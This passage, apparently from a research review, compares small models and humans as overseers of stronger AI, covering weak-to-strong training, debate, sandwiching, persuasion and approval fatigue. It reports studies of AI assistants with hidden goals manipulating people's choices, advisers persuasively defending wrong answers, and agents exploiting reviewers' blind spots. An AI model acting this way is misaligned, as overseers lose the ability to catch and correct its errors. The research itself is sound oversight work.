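Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out an ability that nobody demonstrated in pretraining. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection. But the experiment only tested recognition of everyday objects, which people do very well, and the better student recovered a smaller share of its gap. We can infer little from this one experiment about whether flawed labels could bring out an ability to judge research that no human understands.

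### Supervisors taught with correct answers

Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage both concern the student, but small models and humans also differ in how they learned to supervise. The small model was trained on correct answers, so it learned what the task is, and most of its mistakes come from being too small to do it well. People who oversee a superhuman system will have no such training, because nobody has the correct answers to train them on.

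The difference matters because a person can be wrong about the task itself. For example, a rater who judges whether research plans are safe might trust plans that list many precautions. The rater would soon discover that long lists are a poor guide if they had an answer key, but without one they might apply the same bad rule to every plan for years, and the rule would be easy for a student model to learn.

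In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of the work of making AI safe is like this. They are concerned about a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning later AI. Some of that work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. But some of it consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard for a good answer and which people tend to misjudge systematically. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model shows about a much more capable one.

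People can label examples of a fuzzy concept well. They recognise buses reliably, for example, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Their labels become a problem when their judgements are wrong in a consistent direction. As a historical example, Bowkis and colleagues cite the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists that a substance called the aether carried light waves. Polling more physicists would not have corrected the error, since they shared it.

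Their argument can be put in four steps.

1. Alignment research includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. An agent trained on those judgements will make systematic mistakes on the tasks.
3. Training for human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.
4. In alignment, the usual way of finding such mistakes, which is to act on the results and see what happens, could be catastrophic.

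Conclusion: research could pass extensive human review, indicate that a new model is safe, and be wrong.

A student that copies its raters will approve what they wrongly approve. In step 3, an agent trained for approval can also make mistakes that no human would make, as long as reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which might reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

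Across studies, too, whether errors occur together matters more than how many there are. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are worth little more as evidence than one if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

This case rests on argument rather than experiment. Its second step is probably the weakest, since students in the 2023 experiments often avoided many of their supervisors' systematic mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often human judgement fails on such tasks, but they suggest ways to find out, such as using problems that experts find easy and non-experts find hard, or research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. In both cases the right answer is available, so researchers could measure how people go wrong.

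One response is to train the AI only on questions that people can judge and hope that it does well on the rest. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with chess, training models on correct answers to puzzles that are easy for humans. The models did well on the test puzzles on average, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Results on language tasks were more promising, since large models trained on easy examples often did well overall. But without correct answers to the hard questions, nobody could tell which of these two results they had.

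### The argument for unlike supervisors

So far, a supervisor who differs from the AI sounds like a liability. There is a serious case for the opposite view, and it starts from a theorem. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves. They proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

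Error here is the average squared distance from the correct answers, and misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so more disagreement after training guarantees a larger minimum improvement. For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

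The theorem makes no assumptions about the supervisor, so in principle it covers people. But it does make several about the student:

- The rules the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a blend of any two of them is also a rule it can learn. This is true when training adjusts only a network's last layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network.
- The correct rule is one of them.
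- The student finds the rule that best fits the supervisor's answers over all possible questions, and not just over a sample.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It treats every rule as a point in space. The rules the student can learn fill a region that contains the truth but may not contain the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

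Charikar and colleagues showed that the result still holds approximately when the student can only approximate the correct rule and has limited labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, which covers yes-or-no questions, with an extra error term when the set of rules is not convex.

The student's improvement also closely followed the misfit in practice, when Charikar and colleagues had small networks supervise a much larger one on three datasets of molecular properties. They then chose the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. On one dataset this picked the best of eight, with an error of 1.07 against 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. But this method requires knowing the supervisor's true error, which nobody would know on a superhuman task.

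The theorem is consistent with the evidence on copying. The student that learned to get tax law wrong fits its labels perfectly, so its misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. Disagreement helps only when the student cannot learn the supervisor's mistakes or has not learned them yet.

Disagreement can also be a bad sign. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the student understood the data less well than its supervisor, the misfit measured how much worse the student was. The second assumption had failed because the student could no longer learn the correct rule. This matters when humans oversee an AI on questions about what people want. If the AI has no good internal picture of someone's wishes, its disagreement with that person is not evidence that it has corrected their mistakes.

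*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a more pessimistic result. Under different assumptions, it shows that a student trained on biased labels will not learn the correct rule even with unlimited data. In its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models. This is compatible with the theorem by Charikar and colleagues, which guarantees only that the student improves on its supervisor, not that it learns the correct rule.

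### Learning what the supervisor knows

A supervisor unlike the student might also know things the student doesn't. This is a separate benefit, because here the student gains by accepting the supervisor's answer rather than rejecting it.

The best evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that students tended to improve more when their errors before training were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but much of this was because very different supervisors were often also more accurate. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35.

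This may not apply to people, because the "weak" supervisors were better at the task than the large models were before training. The small supervisors, which had trained on correct answers, averaged 79.2%, while the large models averaged 75.1% before training and reached 82.5% after it. The supervisors may have passed on some of what they learned from the correct answers. A person overseeing a superhuman AI would be worse at the task than the AI from the start and would have no correct answers to learn from.

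The students were also better at rejecting errors than at accepting corrections. They were right 71.9% of the time when the supervisor was wrong and a large model trained on correct answers was right, but 42% of the time when only the supervisor was right. On new questions, students tended to answer as they would have before training. This would protect an AI from some human mistakes but also waste many of the corrections that make people worth consulting.

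### Why accuracy does not settle a supervisor's value

The two benefits conflict, because a student that ignores whatever is foreign to it discards the supervisor's insights along with its mistakes. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) worked out the consequences for students simple enough to analyse exactly.

Their student is linear, which means that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. This describes a network that keeps its internal features fixed and learns only how to weigh them. In the main case, the student keeps the part of the labels that it can express with those features and drops the rest. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out:

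student's error = error with perfect labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

Training improves on the supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that the student filters out is larger than the error the student would have with perfect labels. In Li and Cai's example, supervisors have the same average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A single supervisor could produce both results if its error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student's error with perfect labels were 2. If the student filters out the large part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the small part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's 5.

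Li and Cai proved that even knowing exactly how large the supervisors' errors are and how they correlate is generally not enough to determine how well the student will do. Relying most on the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a serious mistake, because the student may filter out the errors of a less accurate one.

It is also impossible to tell which case applies from the supervisor and the student alone. In another of their examples, every item has three hidden properties, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor labels each item 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The labels and the student are the same in two possible worlds that differ only in the true answers.

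| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The student can't express what the supervisor believes about v. It therefore loses correct knowledge in the first world, where the supervisor is right, and avoids an error in the second, where the supervisor is wrong. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, so without correct answers, any method of deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

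A modest number of correct answers can be enough to choose among supervisors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student. In simulations with 2 supervisors whose errors raised unrelated questions, it took 175 correct answers to tell fairly reliably which of them would improve the student. With 256 supervisors, it took 749. When all the supervisors' errors raised the same question, 100 to 110 were enough however many supervisors there were. But correct answers to ordinary items may miss rare cases entirely, and correct answers may not be available at all for superhuman tasks.

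Li and Cai also used simulations to test how well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they were structured. They designed these examples to show the effect, used only artificial data, and leave open how often it occurs in practice. Their theory also doesn't cover the usual way of training language models, which also changes the internal features. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a person and a small model with equal accuracy would be equally good supervisors.

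### Which effect should be stronger for human labels

According to the theory, a student inherits the errors it can express, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can express common human misconceptions very well. The filtering that Charikar and colleagues and Li and Cai describe should therefore work less well on these misconceptions than on the peculiar errors of a small network. On tasks where people are consistently wrong, the harm from copying their errors will probably outweigh the benefit of a supervisor unlike the student, and experiments with small-model supervisors are likely to make human oversight look better than it is.

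The prediction is different where raters mostly make slips or disagree with one another. Those errors are close to random noise, which strong students filter out well when they have enough labels. A human supervisor could then be better than a small model of the same accuracy, because the small model's errors are at least partly predictable. Hiring five raters per question instead of one may therefore achieve less than it seems to, because a majority vote mainly removes the scattered errors, which training would have reduced anyway, and leaves the shared ones.

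To gain human insights that it lacks, the student has to learn from corrections, and in the study by Goel and colleagues it usually didn't. It is not enough that people's errors overlap less with the student's than another AI's do. A language model may learn people's corrections more easily than a small model's, for the same reason that it learns people's mistakes more easily. Someone who writes down why an answer is wrong uses concepts that the model already has. This is speculation, because the experiments used labels from models, without explanations.

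Better training methods could change which mistakes the student learns. The filtering method in *Trust Functions* is based on the same diagnosis, that students inherit systematic mistakes unless something in the data lets them correct those mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a cruder filter, which kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy. It would help even less with a misconception that raters hold with complete confidence.

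Some of a trained student's mistakes don't come from its supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked at cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak one was unsure. Across four training methods and two datasets about safe and helpful replies, the strong model's variance was the best predictor of these failures. How closely the two models varied together was less informative. Replacing the small model with a person might do little to prevent such failures.

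None of the experiments described here trained a student on both human and small-model labels, so they don't show how often a student copies human mistakes compared with a small model's. To measure this, researchers could have people and a small model label the same questions, choose subsets on which the two are equally accurate, and train identical students on each set of labels. They would then count how often each student repeats its supervisor's errors on new questions. They should also repeat the test with larger students. Larger students copied small models' mistakes less, but they may well copy people's mistakes more, because a larger model is better at predicting what people will say.

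It would also help to know how many human errors are shared and how many are slips. Shi and colleagues collected three unassisted judgements per item, so their data may already contain part of the answer. A wrong answer that all three raters chose is probably a mistake that a student could learn, while one that only a single rater chose was more likely a slip.

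## What overseers gain and lose by questioning, testing and revising

People who check an AI's work can usually do more than give one verdict per item, unlike the small model in a weak-to-strong experiment. Suppose an AI has written a payroll program for a hospital, and a reviewer has to decide whether it counts working hours correctly.

A passive labeler reads the code and gives one verdict. The program subtracts each shift's start time from its end time, which looks right, so the labeler approves it.

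An active overseer might also approve the program at first. They then ask the AI whether it works for night shifts, and the AI says it works for any shift. They test it anyway with a shift from 22:00 to 06:00, get −16 hours, and withdraw their approval.

The active overseer may be no better at programming. They caught the mistake because they knew that hospital staff work at night and because they could run the program. Their question didn't help, because the AI gave a wrong answer that would have reassured a less stubborn reviewer. Questioning and testing can therefore have very different effects. This matters because the main experiments with human overseers are about questioning.

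### When checking is easier than producing

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one also relies on work being easier to check than to produce. Solving a sudoku, for example, may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a payroll program has a fault from a single wrong output, without finding the faulty line or knowing how to fix it.

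Testing is much better at showing that a program is wrong than at showing that it is right, and its value depends heavily on knowing which inputs to test. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, then 100 random inputs have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. A reviewer who already suspects the inputs that fail needs just one test.

Some work, such as a ten-year research plan, cannot be checked with a test run. A long argument may also be valid except for one subtle step, and finding that step may take most of the expertise that went into writing the argument.

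Checking may also get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. If this continues, an unassisted person will gradually lose the advantage of only having to check answers rather than produce them. Someone with a capable model as a critic might keep that advantage, but would also have to judge the criticism, because critics sometimes invent faults.

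### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants could question a chatbot however they liked. They answered multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words that they had five minutes to skim. The table shows how often the answers were correct.

| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
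|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people's combined answers | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Chatbot alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answers, each with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants with the chatbot did about 10 points better than the chatbot alone on both tasks, even though they knew less than it did. They did this by finding things they could check without knowing the subject. Some asked about each answer option separately, as a true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions. If the chatbot called two incompatible options true, they knew at least one answer was wrong. Others asked for definitions and single facts before asking for an overall answer, partly so that a plausible wrong answer wouldn't influence them. For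 the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. They also learned to trust the chatbot's recall of facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, which is a good way to deal with uneven abilities.

There are three reasons to be careful with this result. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. An overseer of superhuman AI couldn't do that, although participants' accuracy hardly rose from the first half to the second. The researchers also left out one person from each group of five because that person did better alone than the chatbot did. Finally, everyone who saw the chatbot's answer could also question it, so the trial can't separate the benefit of asking questions from that of a second opinion. In the study by Shi and colleagues, assisted raters, who mostly got fixed suggestions, caught fewer of the AI's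 errors than unassisted raters did.

The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. On exam questions, the chatbot raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to doubt them.

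### Debate with human judges

In debate, a second debater has a reason to point out the faults in an answer, so the overseer doesn't have to find them alone. The hope is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In the first experiments, debate did not make human judges more accurate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a long story. Some also saw short extracts that human writers had picked to support each of two answers, and others saw the extracts plus an argument for each answer. People did best with the extracts alone. The arguments didn't respond to each other, so the researchers thought rebuttals might help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments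 and allowed five minutes per judgement. When judges had little reason to skip hard questions, they were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, not a significant difference.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different set-up. Their judges couldn't see the story. Two human debaters, drawn mostly from a university debate team, had read it and could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decide when to stop. In the comparison set-up, called consultancy, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half.

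Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. On average, debaters had revealed only 3.5% of the story by the time the judge decided. This suggests that an overseer of a large body of work, such as a million lines of code, may only need to see the parts on which two well-informed parties disagree.

The human debaters stood in for future AI. When GPT-4 replaced them, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and even worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because catching it in a clumsy lie showed them that its answer was wrong.

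Letting judges choose when to stop also introduced a new kind of mistake. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge decided after one round, before either side could respond to the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after changing their mind, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations, which seems like an easy improvement.

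Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters and got much better results. Human judges were right 88% of the time. When they had read a finished debate and were at least 75% confident in their answer, which was the case for 65% of the questions, they were right 94% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether asking questions helped judges. Some judges read a finished debate, and others could comment or ask for clarification after every round. The two groups were equally accurate. The benefit of debate in this experiment therefore seems to have come from the opposing arguments and verified quotations rather than the judge's questions. Someone who reads a finished debate and gives one verdict is much better informed than an ordinary rater, though not much more active.

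Questions may still be useful when overseers have relevant knowledge of their own. The judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story, so they had little basis for a good question. A hospital manager who reviews a payroll program knows things about the hospital that the AI may not have considered.

### The same tasks with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues used model judges as well as human ones, so their study allows a fairly direct comparison.

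| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and small models. Consulting a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for small models. On these figures, small models relied more than people did on an opponent to expose the adviser's errors.

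But the model judges were not small models. The best of them, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the strongest debaters and was weaker only because it couldn't read the story. The comparison also favoured people in some ways. The researchers trained the human judges for weeks and kept only 21 of the original 30, and people and models answered partly different questions. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge.

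The advantage of debate also depends on what the judge can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used only model judges, on tasks that included mathematics and code. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

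Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges of debates of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The table shows the results for people and for four of the models when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

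| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. Gemma 3, the model most like the supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments, went from fairly good to slightly worse than chance. The other two small models also did worse after the debate, though not significantly. If people improve under the same conditions that make small models worse, small models are bad stand-ins for people who supervise through debate.

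The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The percentages for people represent 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. They started below 50% because the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topics. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise would account for just over half of the actual gain. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance in a group of this size. Most of the models already had much of the factual knowledge, which left little room to improve. When the researchers told models to hold general beliefs that were true in half of the cases, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4's. The paper's title is therefore too strong, at least as a statement about AI models in general.

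In an earlier study, some models judged debates better than people did. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Models without special instructions ended at about the same level, but models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

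Experiments by Elasky and colleagues help explain why weaker models sometimes gain nothing from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the judge approved wrong solutions 7–10 percentage points less often. It made no difference in the other two, which included the study's smallest judge, with four billion parameters. The critics in those two were no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges also checked far fewer claims themselves once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Rebuttals added nothing measurable in any combination, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge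 Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

People can also treat opinions as testimony. In the study by Carro and colleagues, some participants discussed the debate in small groups after reading it, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Giving overseers more chances to revise a judgement therefore doesn't always improve it. Taking a vote after the debate worked better. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and 65.3% of the time when votes were weighted by confidence.

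### How questioning lets the AI persuade the overseer

An overseer who asks an AI to explain its answer also gives it a chance to defend a mistake. Michael and colleagues point out that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

Rahman and colleagues measured how often a single adviser changed a human judge's mind. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer 49.3% of the time. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, the judge switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time. Judges were therefore easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood, but they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so they lost about 71 right answers and gained about 62.

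These rates imply a rough threshold. Let p be the judge's accuracy before the conversation, and suppose that the adviser argues for the right answer half of the time. The conversations in which they disagree help on balance if

(1 − p) × 0.747 > p × 0.507

This is true only when p is below about 60%. Someone who knows very little should talk to such an adviser, but someone who is already right two-thirds of the time would do better not to.

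A real AI assistant would usually be right much more than half the time, so listening to it would improve most people's overall accuracy. But an overseer who gives up half of their correct objections after a short conversation will still miss many of the AI's errors.

Adding an opposing debater reduces this harm. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Khan and colleagues found a similar contrast in tests with model judges. Making a single adviser more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, because its arguments for wrong answers improved the most, while making debaters more persuasive raised accuracy, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew with skill. Khan and colleagues doubt that this benefit would hold without verified quotations, since a debater could then make up a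 different story without the judge being able to tell.

AI can also influence decisions that are less like exam questions. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make choices with an AI assistant, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests, and in 65.4% of those, the person made the choice that served this goal. Some of these people might have made the same choice anyway, so the figure doesn't measure persuasion alone.

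In the same study, a second AI read some of the conversations and privately warned the person when it suspected manipulation. The warnings more than halved the assistant's success rate, to 30.4%, even though the second AI was a weaker model than the assistant. But they also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice with an honest assistant. The weaker model was still useful in a way that weak-to-strong experiments don't measure. It only had to detect that the assistant was pushing the person towards a particular fund, which didn't require working out which fund was best.

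### Time, volume and fading skills

Active oversight is slow. Each session in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes. At that speed, one person would need more than 9,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work, to judge the 50,000 chess positions that a small model labelled for Burns and colleagues. Developers who want human judgements therefore have to choose between careful judgements of a few items and quick judgements of many. Choosing quick judgements turns people into passive labellers and removes much of the reason for using them.

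Many overseers don't read what they approve. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. If so, human ability may not be the main limit on oversight for now, because experts can't correct mistakes in code they don't read.

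AI agents, which carry out many steps without instructions for each one, make this worse by repeatedly asking for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also report that experienced developers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, also finds that they use rules of thumb to cope with conflicting demands. Such shortcuts can defeat the purpose of the review. If the AI that wrote the payroll program left out night shifts, it probably left them out of the tests too, so the tests will all pass.

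Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does automatically, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to take over. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time.

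These experiments found that people learned something badly, which doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment. Poor learning is still a problem for oversight, because today's beginners will have to supervise AI in ten years.

A small model with fixed weights labels an item equally well whether it comes first or last in a set of 50,000. A person may get better with practice, get tired, or come to rely on the AI's opinion, so a single measurement of human accuracy can go out of date even if the AI stays the same.

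*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a way to detect when teams are losing their understanding of their own work. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research or code and question the people responsible, who would have to explain them without AI help. If nobody on the team understood an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding than to finding one dangerous piece of code.

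### Giving a small model tools and questions

One objection to treating active oversight as a human advantage is that a small model can do most of the same things. It can run the payroll program, ask the AI about night shifts and change its verdict, and it can repeat this 50,000 times without the boredom a person would feel.

The objection is correct, since the researchers designed the 2023 experiments so that the small models were passive. Some later studies kept this restriction on purpose. Wen and colleagues, for example, disqualified an entry that tested code instead of learning from the weak labels. Anyone comparing small models with people therefore has to separate differences in ability from differences in what the experiments allowed them to do.

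| | One verdict without help | Verdict after questions, criticism or debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Burns and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues, Carro and colleagues |
| Person | Unassisted raters in Shi and colleagues | Bowman and colleagues, Michael and colleagues |

If the participants in the trial by Bowman and colleagues did better than the small models in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, this could be because they were people or because they could ask questions. A fair comparison has to give people and models the same chance to ask questions. Both Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues made such comparisons, and they found a human advantage in some conditions but far from all.

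Uniform weakness, by contrast, belongs to the supervisor, so researchers can't remove it by changing the rules of an experiment. They can partly make up for it by letting the supervisor run tests. A small model that would have approved the payroll program after reading it can probably still see that nobody can have worked −16 hours. Once it has run the test, it judges the program correctly, which the larger model failed to do. Experiments with passive small models may therefore understate what both small models and people could achieve as supervisors.

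Even with tools, a supervisor has to decide what to test. A small model that learned from much the same text as the large one will tend to come up with the same cases and overlook the same ones. A nurse who has worked nights, by contrast, would probably test a night shift first. If this is right, asking questions and running tests should help people more than they help small models, because people are more likely to have doubts that the AI doesn't share.

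Studies so far haven't shown that asking questions helps overseers. Khan and colleagues found no benefit for human judges, and preliminary tests by Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit for model judges. But both groups had few doubts of their own to raise, because the human judges hadn't read the story under discussion and the model judges were weaker than the models they questioned.

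## Experiments with supervisors that resemble people more closely

People differ from small models in so many ways that a direct comparison can't show which differences matter. Researchers can learn more by giving the weak supervisor one or two human properties at a time. Some have trained models on the work of real people with limited skill. Others have proposed weak models that ask questions, or have used several supervisors that know different things.

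### People of limited skill

Burns and colleagues suggested third graders as supervisors and compared the gap in ability they were interested in to the gap between a third grader and a twelfth grader. The studies described here used other people of limited skill, mostly crowd workers and weak chess players.

Chess is convenient because a huge number of games by players of known skill are on record. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained separate language models to predict the next move in online games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability, those trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

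The models could outperform the players they learned from because weak players blunder at different moments, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a particular player would make. Playing the most likely move is like taking a majority vote among thousands of players. This only works if their mistakes differ, and models trained on less varied games did not outperform the players. The experiment therefore supports the view that training removes scattered human errors. But these models started with no knowledge of chess or anything else, so they could only average out mistakes. A model that already knows more than its supervisors, and knows what people commonly get wrong, might behave differently.

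Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a student with much more prior knowledge. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. One copy learned from crowd workers' labels and another from GPT-4o's. The copy trained on human labels matched the majority verdict of four people 65.5% of the time, and the other matched it 65.2% of the time.

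This is only weak evidence that the source of the labels makes no difference. GPT-4o is not a small model, and the researchers did not match the accuracy of the two sets of labels. GPT-4o had also learned from human ratings, and the researchers suspect that these ratings limit how well it can judge helpfulness. Its labels may therefore repeat many of the crowd workers' mistakes.

Human labels did better in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026). Four language models trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9–3.3 F1 points higher than the same models trained on 1,497 labels from a large language model. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.) Using all 11,451 of the large model's labels, which cost less than 70 cents to produce, reduced the gap to 1.1–2.3 points. However, the human labels may have done better simply because they were more accurate.

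In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) come closest to comparing small models with humans as overseers, because they used both small models and people working under time pressure as unreliable supervisors. However, they tested whether standard training methods still work with such supervision, not which kind of supervisor is better. Models still learned something from unreliable demonstrations, but a common method of training on comparisons between answers brought no further improvement. Using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations, and then training on the corrected set, worked better.

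Very weak human labels may be almost useless. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The five were right on about 60% of test pairs, while a model trained on correct labels was right on 80.5%. Giving the model examples labelled by people did not bring out its full ability, but there were only 48 examples and just 53.8% of the labels were correct, so they contained hardly any information about the task.

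### Artificial sandwiching

Artificial sandwiching replaces the non-expert in a sandwiching trial with a deliberately weakened model. This setup allows questions and revised judgments from the weakened model, and researchers can test a new method in hours instead of spending weeks recruiting people.

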